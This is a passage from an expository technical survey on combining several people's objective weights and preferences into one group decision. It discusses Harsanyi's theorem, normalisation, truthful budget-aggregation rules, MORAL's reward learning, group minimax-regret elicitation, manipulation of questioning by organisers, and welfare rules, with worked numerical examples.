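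The theorem does not determine the multipliers. Each of C, B and A is the best option for some t between 0.2 and 0.9, so the panel could pick any of the three and still satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. To justify equal multipliers, the panel needs a reason to treat its members alike and a way to put their utilities on a common scale.

Critics dispute both the theorem's assumptions and what it shows. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the expected-utility axioms are too strict for group preferences, because a group may reasonably care about fair chances. Suppose a panel has two members, at t = 0.1 and t = 0.9. Option A gives them utilities of 1 and 9, option C gives them 9 and 1, and a coin toss between A and C gives each an expected utility of 5. The total is 10 in all three cases, so with equal multipliers the group has to be indifferent between them. Diamond thought the group could prefer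 the coin toss because it gives both members a chance of the higher utility.

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the utilities in the theorem only represent people's choices under risk. A person's well-being could be a curved function of that utility, so the sum of utilities would not measure total well-being. John Weymark later developed this objection in detail. The theorem remains mathematically valid, but the objection weakens the claim that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one with the greatest total well-being.

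Later work showed that the result can also fail when people disagree about probabilities as well as values. A panel can avoid this problem if its members accept the same simulated outcomes for each policy and differ only in their weights.

### Normalisation as a value judgement

Comparisons reveal only the direction of each member's weight vector, so the analyst must choose its length before averaging, and that choice determines how much each member counts. The table shows the aggregate t, and the option it selects, for the running panel and for a panel of two members at t = 0.9 and t = 0.45.

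| Convention | What is worth the same to everyone | Running panel | Members at 0.9 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | One extra unit of every objective | 0.550 (B) | 0.675 (A) |
| Weights have length 1 | The member's ideal outcome vector of length 1 | 0.540 (B) | 0.648 (B) |
| Utility range is 1 | The gap between the best and worst options | 0.531 (B) | 0.538 (B) |
| Weight on second objective is 1 | One extra unit of the second objective | 0.777 (A) | 0.831 (A) |
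| Weight on first objective is 1 | One extra unit of the first objective | 0.378 (B) | 0.600 (B) |

In the two-member panel, the choice of vector length changes the decision. When each member's weights sum to 1, the member at 0.9 gains 2.1 if the panel picks A instead of B, and the other member loses 1.95, so A has the higher total. When each vector has a Euclidean length of 1, the gain is 2.32 and the loss is 2.74, so B has the higher total. Asking the members for more comparisons could not settle which convention is right.

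Each convention implies a view about whose preferences are strong. Scaling weights to length 1 instead of making them sum to 1 gives more influence to people who spread their weight evenly. With six objectives, someone who weights them all equally counts √6 times (about 2.4 times) as much as someone who cares about only one. A panel might think that single-minded members deserve less influence, but it should not adopt that view just because an algorithm uses vectors of length 1. Zilberstein and colleagues describe averaging unit-length vectors, and note that weights that sum to 1 would work equally well, as long as everyone's weights follow the same convention.

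Setting each member's utility range to 1 gives everyone the same amount at stake, which seems fairer, but the range depends on which options are on the list. In the two-member panel, C is nobody's favourite, yet withdrawing it raises the aggregate t from 0.538 to 2/3 and turns a clear win for B into a tie. With only two options, this convention always amounts to a majority vote, because each member's preferred option scores exactly 1 more than the other.

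The first two conventions have a different weakness: they depend on the units of the objectives. Suppose the analyst records the first objective in tens, so that A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0.7, 6). Each member's weight on that objective becomes ten times larger. If the analyst then rescales each member's weights to sum to 1 and averages them, the result corresponds to t = 0.61 in the original units, and the two-member panel switches from A to B. Rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1 removes the dependence on the original units, but the result then depends on the chosen endpoints.

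### Geometric means of ratios

Someone who does not want to choose a length can combine the ratios between weights instead. This is the usual approach in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. In AHP, participants judge how many times more important one attribute is than another, typically on a scale from 1 to 9. Zilberstein and colleagues report that OPTN used AHP to help set the weights in its organ allocation scores. Participants compared attributes such as blood type and distance, with all else equal. The question does not specify an amount of either attribute, although a weight has meaning only relative to a unit.

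In the running panel, the ratios of the first weight to the second are 0.25, 1.22 and 9. Their arithmetic mean is 3.49, which gives t = 0.777 and selects A. The ratios of the second weight to the first are 4, 0.82 and 0.11. Their arithmetic mean is 1.64, which gives t = 0.378 and selects B. The last two rows of the table above show these results. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n members' ratios, gives the same t whichever ratio is used. It is 1.40 for the first set of ratios and 1/1.40 for the second, and both give t = 0.584, which selects B.

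With the geometric mean, the length of each member's weight vector does not affect the decision. Doubling all of one member's weights leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so the ratios in the combined vector stay the same too. Changing an objective's units changes its weight relative to the others by the same factor for every member and in the combined vector, so the decision stays the same.

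However, extreme ratios have a large effect on the geometric aggregate. If member 3's t were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the arithmetic mean of t would rise only from 0.55 to 0.58, but the geometric aggregate would rise from 0.584 to 0.757, enough to switch the decision to A. If any member gives an objective zero weight, the group's weight on it is also zero, regardless of the other members' weights.

With three or more objectives, the geometric mean can also reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose two members have weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Both would accept a loss of 7 on the second objective for a gain of 1 on each of the others, since this raises their utility by 0.2. The geometric means, rescaled to sum to 1, are about (0.42, 0.15, 0.42). These give the second objective more weight than either member did, and the same trade-off now lowers utility by 0.2. Under the arithmetic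 mean, (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), it still raises utility by 0.2. By Harsanyi's argument, any rule that can produce something other than a weighted average of the members' weights can reverse a unanimous preference.

### Medians and societal trade-offs

With two objectives, taking the median of t has the same effect as following the majority's answers, and it limits the influence of extreme members. With more objectives, taking the median of each weight separately may not produce a usable vector. If three members each care about a different objective, their weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the medians are (0, 0, 0). The analyst could rescale the medians to sum to 1 in less extreme cases, but not when they are all zero.

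Taking medians of ratios causes a different problem. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, proposed that a society agree on numerical trade-offs between activities with bad side effects, such as clearing forest, burning gasoline and creating landfill trash. In their example, each of three voters says how many units of one activity are as bad as one unit of another. Each voter's answers are consistent because the first two columns multiply to give the third.

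| | Gallons of gasoline per acre of forest | Bags of trash per gallon | Bags of trash per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |
| Linear rule | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Geometric mean | 182 | 1.82 | 330 |

No set of weights fits all three medians. Two of them together imply that losing an acre of forest is as bad as 200 × 2 = 400 bags of trash, but the direct median is 300.

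*Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) looks for consistent trade-offs that stay as close as possible to the votes. Its linear rule minimises the sum of the absolute differences between the chosen trade-offs and the votes, over all voters and all pairs of activities. The rule keeps the two medians with the largest numbers, because departing from those would add the most to the sum, and changes the number of bags per gallon from 2 to 1.5. But if forest is measured in units 10,000 times smaller, the numbers involving forest become smaller than the number of bags per gallon. The rule then keeps 2 bags per gallon, and an acre becomes as bad as 150 gallons instead of 200. The unit used to measure forest should not affect the trade-off between gasoline and trash.

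The researchers therefore recommend measuring differences between the logarithms of the ratios. Doubling a ratio and halving it then count as equally large departures, and the choice of units no longer matters. They prove that this is the only rule of its kind that makes every score independent of the units and picks the median when there are two activities. An analyst can compute it with a linear program. *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs*, by Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, later presented a substantially faster method.

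The logarithmic rule can produce ties. In the example, the medians disagree by a factor of 4/3, and every way of splitting that factor among the three ratios has the same score. The tied solutions include the linear rule's answers with both units of forest, and the geometric mean, which divides the factor equally. The geometric mean minimises squared rather than absolute differences between logarithms, so it always gives consistent ratios but is more sensitive to extreme votes.

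Conitzer and colleagues also show that their rules find the most likely true trade-offs if each vote is a noisy observation of the truth. This helps justify the rules when voters are estimating a fact, but Conitzer and colleagues doubt that a correct exchange rate between gasoline and trash exists. If the voters have different values, the statistical argument treats their disagreement as error, much as pooling answers does.

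Medians also depend on how finely the analyst divides the objectives. In their earlier paper, Conitzer and colleagues split the harm from gasoline into global warming and energy dependence, with one unit of gasoline contributing one unit of each. Three voters value these harms, in units of trash, at (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The median for each harm is 1, so a unit of gasoline is as bad as 2 units of trash. If the voters compare gasoline with trash directly, their values are 3, 3 and 2, and the median is 3. Whoever draws up the list of objectives can therefore influence the result. Arithmetic means avoid the discrepancy here, since the means for the two harms are 4/3 each and add up to 8/3, the mean of the direct comparisons.

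### Exaggeration and moving phantoms

Averaging gives members a reason to answer dishonestly. In the two-member panel, with weights summing to 1, the honest mean of 0.675 selects A. The member whose t is 0.45 prefers B and can get it by answering every question as if t were 0.4, which lowers the mean to 0.65. The member whose t is 0.9 can respond by answering as if t were 1, which raises the mean to 0.70 and restores A. If both exaggerate as far as they can, one answers as if t were 0 and the other as if t were 1, and the mean is 0.5.

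*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) studies rules that remove this incentive. The paper is about dividing a public budget, but its mathematics also applies to reward weights, because budget shares are non-negative and sum to 1. For two objectives, it builds on a result by the economist Hervé Moulin. The analyst adds n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantoms, to the n members' values of t and takes the median of all the numbers. With two members at 0.45 and 0.9 and evenly spaced phantoms at 0, 0.5 and 1, the median is 0.5, so the panel picks B.

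Neither member can gain by exaggerating. The member at 0.9 is already above the median, so claiming a higher value changes nothing, and claiming a value below 0.5 could only lower the median. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the other member. The median stays at 0.5, the same value that averaging reaches after both members exaggerate as much as they can.

With more objectives, the medians of the individual weights have to sum to 1. Freeman and colleagues achieve this by letting the phantoms move:

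1. Place all n + 1 phantoms at 0. The median for every objective is then 0.
2. Raise the phantoms gradually, using the same positions for every objective. The medians rise or stay where they are.
3. Stop when the medians sum to 1, and use them as the group's weights.

The phantoms may rise at different speeds, and each pattern of movement defines a different rule. In the independent markets rule, they are evenly spaced at 0, s, 2s, ..., ns, with each capped at 1. In the example of the three members who each care about one objective, the members contribute the values 1, 0 and 0 for each objective, and the phantoms contribute 0, s, 2s and 3s. The median is s for every objective, so the phantoms stop at s = 1/3, where the three medians sum to 1. The group's weights are then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whereas ordinary medians would give zero for all three.

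Freeman and colleagues prove that members cannot gain by influencing where the phantoms stop. Their proof separates the effect of a false report into two parts. First, if the phantoms stayed where they were, a false report could only leave each median unchanged or move it away from the member's true weight. Second, the phantoms shift to make the medians sum to 1 again. This shift may bring some medians closer to the member's true weights, but the total improvement is never larger than the total movement away in the first part.

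The proof assumes that members have ℓ1 preferences, meaning that each member judges the group's weights by the sum of their absolute differences from the member's own weights. This is plausible for someone dividing a budget, but a panel member may care only about which option the weights select. With two objectives the difference is harmless, because moving the weight t further from a member's own value never leads to an option that member likes better.

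With three objectives, a member can get the decision they want by exaggerating, even when this moves the group's weights further from their own. In one of Freeman and colleagues' examples, the members' weights are (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the independent markets rule returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Suppose the panel then has to decide whether to accept a loss of 4 on the second objective for a gain of 5 on the third. The first member would accept, but under the group's weights the trade is a loss of 0.6. If that member falsely reports (0, 0, 1), the rule returns (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the panel accepts. The total distance between the group's weights and the member's true weights rises from 0.8 to 1.0, so the theorem still holds.

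Moving-phantom rules also differ in how they treat minorities. The rule that minimises the total distance from everyone's weights is truthful under ℓ1 preferences, but if 100 people care only about the first objective and 99 care only about the second, it gives the first objective all the weight. The independent markets rule is proportional, so if six people out of ten care only about the first objective, three only about the second and one only about the third, it returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If two panels each arrive at the same weights, merging them also leaves those weights unchanged.

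The independent markets rule is proportional, but it can return weights that are further from every member's report than some alternative. If two members report (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although their arithmetic mean, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), is closer to both reports. This can change decisions, since both members would accept losses of 1.8 on each of the last two objectives for a gain of 1 on the first, but the group's weights reject that trade. Freeman and colleagues prove that, once there are enough objectives, the distance-minimising rule is the only moving-phantom rule that never returns weights everyone could improve on, so no rule in that family has both this property and proportionality.

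In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found truthful rules for three or more alternatives that are not moving-phantom rules. But they also proved that the known lower limits on unfairness for moving-phantom rules apply to all truthful rules that vary continuously with the reports and treat people and alternatives symmetrically. They measured unfairness by the largest possible distance between a rule's result and a fair share.

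### Asking how much each expert should count

An analyst can determine the multipliers by asking further questions instead of fixing them by a formula. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) does this for a software agent that learns from several experts. Each expert demonstrates how to behave rather than stating weights, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations.

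These learned rewards become the objectives of a new problem, in which the unknown weights determine how much each expert counts. The program starts by treating all non-negative weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely. It trains the agent on the average weights, shows someone two examples of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. It then updates the probabilities using the Bradley–Terry model and repeats. Each question compares the pair of examples, among those sampled during training, that should rule out the most weight vectors whichever answer the person gives.

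The learned rewards may have very different scales, so the program divides each expert's reward by the size of the total that an imitation of that expert would earn under that reward. This makes every expert's own behaviour worth the same amount. The normalisation affects how strongly a single answer changes the estimated weights, but it does not determine how much each expert counts, because the answers to later questions can offset it.

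MORAL moves the aggregation problem to its later questions, which Peschl and colleagues note require a single expert to decide which compromise the agent should pursue. In the running example, member 3 could, as that expert, put all the weight on their own preferences, and the panel would get A. If several people answered, the analyst would again have to combine conflicting comparisons.

The researchers tested MORAL in simulations with automatically generated answers. In one, an agent on a small grid could rescue six people or spend time putting out a fire, with rescues taking priority. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. An agent trained with an established method that learns a reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps on the fire after 1,000 questions. MORAL had more information, since it also received demonstrations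 of rescues and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

In another simulation, two experts had conflicting priorities, one favoring helping people and the other favoring cleaning floor tiles. With a third reward for delivering packages, 25 questions were usually enough to find a policy close to the requested balance between the three tasks. The match became much worse when even 10% of the answers were random.

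Both of these experts also avoided breaking vases. When Peschl and colleagues combined only the two experts' rewards and always answered in favour of the behaviour that broke more vases, the agent still learned to break fewer. No non-negative combination of the two rewards could make breaking vases worthwhile, for the same reason that no weighted average of the panel's weights can have t above 0.9. This protection depends on the experts' agreement, because if one expert's reward had favoured breaking vases, the person answering the questions could have given that expert all the weight.

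## Minimax regret for the whole group

An analyst can apply minimax regret to the panel's total utility and ask questions until no other option could have a much higher total than the recommended one. Averaging the members' weights would require accurate estimates of all of them, which the panel doesn't need if it only has to pick one of A, B and C.

### Group regret under summed utility

The analyst keeps a separate feasible region Wᵢ for each member i, so one person's answers never cut another person's region. If the panel picks x, its group regret is

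max over y of Σᵢ max over wᵢ in Wᵢ of wᵢ·(y − x).

The part after the summation sign is the pairwise max regret of x against y for one member. Dividing the result by the number of members gives the average group regret.

For fixed x and y, the panel's worst case is the sum of its members' worst cases, because one member's weights don't constrain another's. Each member's worst case takes one linear program. A panel of 12 choosing among 100 options needs 12 × 9,900 = 118,800 programs at the start, but after one member answers a question, only that member's 9,900 have to be solved again.

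The rival cannot be chosen separately for each member, so the analyst has to add up the members' losses for one rival at a time. Suppose the analyst has interviewed the three members separately until each one's own max regret reached zero. If the panel picks B, member 1 could lose up to 4 compared with C, and member 3 could lose up to 3 compared with A. These losses add up to 7, but no single alternative could cause both.

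| Member | Range of t | Most that C could gain over B | Most that A could gain over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4/11 | 4 | −2.73 |
| 2 | 4/11 to 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 to 1 | −3.33 | 3 |
| Total | | 0.67 | 0.27 |

A negative entry means that the member would be worse off under the rival by at least that amount. B's group regret is 2/3, or 2/9 per member, and the rival is C. A and C have much higher regret per member, at 3.13 and 3.54. The analyst therefore recommends B but cannot yet prove that it has the highest total utility.

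The same figure follows from the mean of t, since total utility depends only on that mean. Average group regret is the max regret of one imaginary person whose feasible region contains every possible mean, here from 0.34 to 0.68. Pooling creates a different imaginary person because it forces the members' answers to agree with each other.

Unlike a single respondent's result, the panel's result still depends on the normalisation when regret is zero.

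### Choosing whom to ask

For one respondent, the current-solution query would compare B with C, and the answer "B over C" would eliminate B's regret against C. In this panel, the analyst already knows which of the two each member prefers, but not by how much. B's regret against C will fall only if a question raises the lowest possible value of some member's t.

The only comparison between the real options still open is whether member 2 prefers A or C. The other two members' ranges of t already fix their complete rankings. Member 2 chooses A, so that member's t is at least 0.5. The most that C could gain over B for member 2 falls from 0 to −1.5. This lowers C's largest possible total gain over B to −0.83, so C can no longer have a higher total than B. A's total could still exceed B's by 3/11, so B's average group regret is now 1/11. If member 2 had chosen C, the lower end of the range would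 have stayed at 4/11 and the average regret at 2/9.

The analyst now knows every member's ranking of A, B and C, so to make further progress they must ask about hypothetical options or strength of preference. For example, the analyst could offer member 3 a choice between one extra unit of the first objective and 20 extra units of the second. Member 3 would take the 20 units, so t is at most 20/21. The most A could gain over B for this member then falls from 3 to 2.57, so A can no longer lead B in the total. Group regret is zero after seven answers, five from the separate interviews and two more.

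Suitable hypothetical questions to member 1 or member 2 would also have worked. A question about strength of preference could have worked too, such as asking member 2 whether the improvement from A to B matters more than the improvement from C to A. But member 2 values these improvements at 1.05 and 1.0, which are so close that a wrong answer would be likely.

In general, the analyst must choose both a respondent and a question, and can do so by estimating how much each pairing would lower the group regret. A member whose weights are very uncertain may not be worth asking if that uncertainty does not affect how the leading option compares with its rival. In a large panel, any one answer changes the range of possible mean weights only slightly. The guarantee becomes more pessimistic as the panel grows, because it is calculated with everyone's weights at their most damaging values at the same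 time.

### Regret measured in votes

The same approach works when the panel's collective score comes from a voting rule. Lu and Boutilier were the first to apply minimax regret to voting, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*. Their longer paper, *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (2020), also covers choosing a shortlist.

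Their method uses each voter's ranking of the options instead of objectives or weights. The analyst learns part of each ranking from the voter's answers and can infer more, such as that a voter who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. An option's max regret is the most points by which it could trail the true winner, over every way of completing the rankings.

With the Borda count, each voter's contribution to the regret is easy to work out. If the analyst knows that a voter prefers x to y and ranks another option between them, x gets at least two points more than y from that voter. If the analyst doesn't know which of the two the voter prefers, the worst case puts y above x with as many other options as possible in between. Every voter contributes the same range of points, so the analyst doesn't have to normalise anyone's utility, but the scores ignore how strongly people feel.

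Some voting rules need more computation because the worst case for the whole electorate can't be found by working out each voter's worst case separately. The table gives Lu and Boutilier's running times for n voters and m options.

| Rule | Winning option | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and other rules that give points for each position | Most points | n × m³ |
| Egalitarian | Best position in the ranking that treats it worst | n × m³ |
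| Maximin voting | Most supporters in its least favourable head-to-head contest | n × m⁴ |
| Bucklin | In the top k places for a majority, with the smallest k | n × m⁵ |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head victories | No known method is fast on every large instance |

Plurality with a run-off is in the same difficult category as Copeland. For a small panel with few options, a computer could still check every possible completion.

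The option with the lowest max regret is sometimes one that cannot win. Suppose every voter approves of two options. Ten voters approve of a and b, ten approve of b and c, and 21 others rank either a or c first and do not approve of b. Option b has 20 points and cannot win, because the 21 voters must give at least 11 points to either a or c, bringing that option's total to at least 21. But b can trail the winner by at most 11 points, while a and c could each trail by 21. Lu and Boutilier defend choosing b because the analyst doesn't know whether a or c is the good choice.

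### Lu and Boutilier's questions and experiments

Their version of the current-solution strategy focuses on the recommended option and the rival that could beat it by the most. If a voter hasn't shown which of the two they prefer, the best question for that voter is the direct comparison. Otherwise, the best question involves a third option whose position in the voter's ranking affects the gap between the two. For instance, if a voter prefers the rival, learning that they rank a third option above both would narrow the rival's possible lead.

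The strategy picks the voter and question that would reduce regret the most if the voter gave the more helpful answer. Lu and Boutilier prove that, for rules that award points by position, the strategy never asks a question whose answer is already implied and always ends with a winner. They also tested a version in which voters name their next favourite, so the analyst only has to decide whom to ask.

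The experiments applied the method, with the Borda count, to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and to 3,662 ballots that ranked all 12 candidates in the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 election. The table shows the average number of questions per voter needed to prove which option won.

| Strategy | Sushi, comparisons | Dublin, comparisons | Sushi, next favourites | Dublin, next favourites |
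|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current solution | 11.8 | 18.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Most new information about rankings | 20.6 | 31.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Random | 20.6 | 31.2 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

Sorting all the options would have taken about 25 comparisons per voter for the sushi and 33 for the candidates. Choosing questions to gain the most new information was no better than choosing them at random, because much of that information didn't affect who won. The savings were larger when an approximate answer was enough. In the Dublin data, the current-solution strategy took 5.8 comparisons per voter to reduce max regret to 18% of its starting value, while random questions took 24.0. Choosing each question took a few milliseconds.

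The preferences came from real people, but a program looked up every answer in a completed ranking, so nobody could make a mistake or change their mind while answering. The Dublin voters were also unusual in ranking all 12 candidates, which only about 8% of the ballots did. In simulated elections, Lu and Boutilier found that the strategy needed more questions when voters' rankings were less alike, and almost complete rankings when they were close to random. The strategy may therefore save fewer questions than these averages suggest when a panel is called together because its members disagree.

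Panel members may also have to wait for one another, because the next question depends on everyone's answers so far. Lu and Boutilier acknowledge that questioning many people at once, in a few larger rounds, would interrupt them less often.

For shortlists, they score a list by each voter's favourite option on it. Finding the list with the lowest max regret is computationally hard, so they build it one option at a time, always adding the one that gives the lowest max regret. With 100 voters, this method took about 20 comparisons per voter to find three kinds of sushi, compared with about 25 for random questions. Finding four Dublin candidates took about 15, compared with about 22 for random questions.

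### Combining the Borda count with linear utilities

Knowing that utilities are linear lets the analyst infer much more from each answer. When member 1 says "C over B", t must be below 4/11, which gives the complete ranking C, B, A. Member 3's answer "A over B" gives the ranking A, B, C. If member 2 then says "B over A" and "B over C", B must have four Borda points, and neither rival can have more than three. Without the linear model, the same four answers would leave open where member 1 ranks A and where member 3 ranks C, and B could still trail either rival by three points.

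Benabbou, Di Sabatino Di Diodoro and colleagues (2016) built a method on inferences like these in *Incremental Preference Elicitation in Multi-Attribute Domains for Choice and Ranking*. They keep a feasible region for each person and measure group regret in Borda points. Group regret can still be split by person, but a linear program is no longer enough to find each person's worst case. This is because an option's Borda score jumps whenever it overtakes another option, instead of changing smoothly with the weights as its utility does.

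The program therefore includes yes-or-no variables that record which other options lie between the recommended option and its rival. It looks for feasible weights that put as many options as possible between the two when the rival could be ahead, and as few as possible when the recommended option is certain to be at least as good. Linear programs first identify the options whose position is already settled. If the problem is still too large, the researchers let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This can only overstate the regret, so the guarantee still holds, and it cut the first calculation from about 30 seconds to one.

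They compared two ways of choosing questions. The first adapts Lu and Boutilier's strategy and checks every combination of person and question to find the one that could reduce regret the most. The second picks a person at random. If that person's answers don't yet show whether they prefer the recommended option or its rival, it asks them directly. If the answers already show this, it picks a random option that might lie between the two and asks the person to compare it with one of them. When the person can reveal nothing more about the gap between the two options, it moves on to someone else.

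In simulations with ten people, 30 options and five objectives, the adapted strategy reduced max regret to below 10% of its starting value after 20 questions per person. Lu and Boutilier's original strategy, which ignores the linear structure, left it above 40%. After 30 questions the adapted strategy had identified the winner, while max regret under the original was still about 40%. To the researchers' surprise, the random strategy did better than the adapted one and needed far less computation. In this setting, most of the benefit came from the linear model and from asking about the right options, and choosing the respondent carefully added little.

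A further experiment measured how many questions an analyst saves by choosing them with the group's decision in mind. The task was to find the ten options with the most Borda points. The group method finds the winner, sets it aside, then looks for the next. The individual method uses regret-based questions to rank the options for each person, then adds up the scores. The table shows the average number of questions per person.

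| People | Options | Objectives | Group method | Individual method | Complete sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 5 | 43.3 | 58.7 | 147.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 43.7 | 67.4 | 282.2 |
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 51.1 | 87.2 | 147.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 93.3 | 178.2 | 147.2 |

The group method needed between 26% and 48% fewer questions than the individual method. It used most of its questions to find the first option and fewer for each later option. With ten objectives, the individual method did even worse than sorting, although sorting doesn't use the linear model.

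However, finding just the winner still took 30 to 35 questions per person with five objectives and slightly over 50 with seven. In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, roughly 50 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate six weights accurately. The experiments are not directly comparable, but they suggest that proving which option has the most Borda points can take as much effort as estimating everyone's weights, which the panel could then reuse.

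Stopping early avoids much of this effort. The option Benabbou and colleagues recommended was usually close to the true winner after only a few questions, well before they could prove it was. But they drew the options and weights at random, and their simulated respondents never made mistakes. Interviews might be shorter if members share similar weights, but would have to be longer if they make errors.

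### Learning from earlier interviews

Keeping a separate region for each member means starting every interview without using earlier members' answers. If the first 20 people all care more about safety than speed, the analyst might reasonably expect the next person to do the same.

Hines and Larson (2011) use the preferences of people already interviewed to make later interviews more efficient. They argue that existing methods either require strong prior knowledge about preferences or are too cautious to be efficient. Their method uses non-parametric statistics, so it doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution of preferences. It also lets the analyst choose how to balance prior knowledge against efficiency.

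An analyst who starts an interview with only the range of t values observed so far saves some questions but may exclude the right answer. If people arrive in random order and no two have the same t, the chance of excluding it is 10% in the twentieth interview and two in three in the third, so a panel of three has almost nothing to gain from this shortcut.

People with unusual weights are the most likely to be excluded. If the analyst interviewed members 1 and 2 first and assumed that member 3 was somewhere between them, the region for member 3 would run from 0.2 to 0.55 and could never include 0.9. Max regret would no longer be a guarantee. It is safer to use earlier interviews only to choose the first questions and to leave the new member's feasible region at full size. A bad guess would waste only a question or two, without ruling out anyone's true preferences.

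### How the choice of questions can decide the winner

Under minimax regret, whoever chooses the questions can also influence the outcome. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) shows that someone who knows the voters' preferences can often make a favoured option win by asking only certain questions, even though every voter answers truthfully.

Dey's simplest example uses plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. Suppose one voter out of 12 ranks w first and the other 11 rank x first. The organiser asks each voter only about options they consider worse than w. The organiser then knows that w has at least one first place. A rival could have at most the other 11, so w could trail the winner by at most 10 votes. Any other option could trail by 12, because it might have no first places while w has all 12. The minimax-regret rule therefore chooses w.

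The same approach works for Borda, maximin voting, Copeland, Bucklin and many other rules. The organiser reveals every comparison that the favoured option wins and no others. Dey proves that the favoured option is then the only winner unless its true score is the lowest possible, which under Borda means that every voter ranks it last.

Dey's theorem is about rankings, but the problem remains with linear utilities. In the running example, two truthful answers are enough to make either A or C the recommended option, even though B has the highest total utility. The table shows each option's average group regret.

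| Answers collected | A | B | C | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 10 | B |
| Member 1: C over B. Member 2: B over A | 10 | 4 | 3.54 | C |
| Member 2: A over C. Member 3: A over B | 2.5 | 3 | 10 | A |
| Every comparison of A, B and C | 2.5 | 0.09 | 3.54 | B |

An organiser who wants A to be chosen does not ask member 1 anything or ask member 2 to compare A with B, because the answers would reduce B's regret without changing A's.

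The manipulation depends on stopping early. In the plurality example, w wins with a max regret of 10 votes out of a possible 12, which hardly supports choosing it. If the panel commits in advance to continue until average group regret is at most 0.5, neither two-answer manipulation can succeed. If the answers are correct and the utilities are linear, the guarantee holds however the organiser chose the questions. At zero regret, the organiser can influence the result only if there is an exact tie. Dey's objection is therefore strongest when an organisation has to decide from the preferences it already has, and weaker when it can keep asking questions.

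This safeguard works only if the organiser cannot change the tolerance after seeing the answers. Publishing the answers and the regret of every option would also help, because anyone could then check the calculation and see which comparisons are missing. A panel worried about privacy could give this information to an independent auditor instead.

Dey proposes a different safeguard: a minimum number of voters who must have compared each pair of options. This makes finding a successful manipulation NP-complete for all the voting rules named above, so no known method can find one quickly in every large election. But a manipulation may still exist, and an organiser with a dozen voters and three options could try every possibility. In the running example, requiring at least one member's preference for each pair would block neither manipulation, because the analyst can infer the missing comparisons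 from the linear model, but requiring at least two would block both. Small panels may benefit more from the extra information these minimums provide than from the difficulty of computing a manipulation.

Another possibility is to choose the questions at random. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, analyse a method in which each voter ranks a random subset of the options. Even subsets of two are enough to estimate Borda scores. An option that beats seven of its nine rivals in a voter's ranking has a 7/9 chance of winning a comparison with a randomly chosen rival, so its average chance of winning across voters is proportional to its Borda score.

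In Bentert and Skowron's simulations, selecting questions at random usually gave more accurate results than asking voters for only their top few choices, except when preferences had very little structure. They did not study manipulation, but random selection would also prevent an organiser from picking convenient questions, provided nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a favourable set. Random selection typically needs a few hundred voters to be reasonably accurate, so a panel of 12 would do better to use questions chosen by minimax regret, with a fixed stopping rule.

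Members could also use the questions to answer strategically. If member 2 is asked "A or C?" late on, they may guess that these options could still win and adjust their answer. Lu and Boutilier warn that a group of voters could use what the questions reveal to coordinate false answers, and their method doesn't protect against this. Keeping members from discussing the questions until everyone has finished would make coordination harder, but it would also prevent them from learning from each other before they answer.

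## Voting and welfare rules over outcomes, and the weights they imply

Instead of adding up utilities or Borda points, a panel could choose the option with the highest utility for its worst-off member, or the one with the highest product of utilities, known as Nash welfare. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares similar rules for a power grid that cannot accept everything its solar producers generate. Minimising the total cut wastes the least power, while minimising the largest individual cut spreads the cuts across producers. Maximising the product of the accepted amounts ensures that the grid takes some power from every producer. A program that optimises a weighted sum can follow such a rule only if some weight vector leads to the same choice.

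### An outcome that no weights select

Suppose the two-member panel from Diamond's example, at t = 0.1 and t = 0.9, can choose A, C or a compromise G = (4, 4).

| Choice | Member at 0.1 | Member at 0.9 | Total | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and C (expected) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

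If the panel cannot randomise, the worst-off rule and Nash welfare both select G. No single weight vector makes G the best option, because either A or C always scores at least 5 and G scores only 4, so better estimates of the members' weights would not help.

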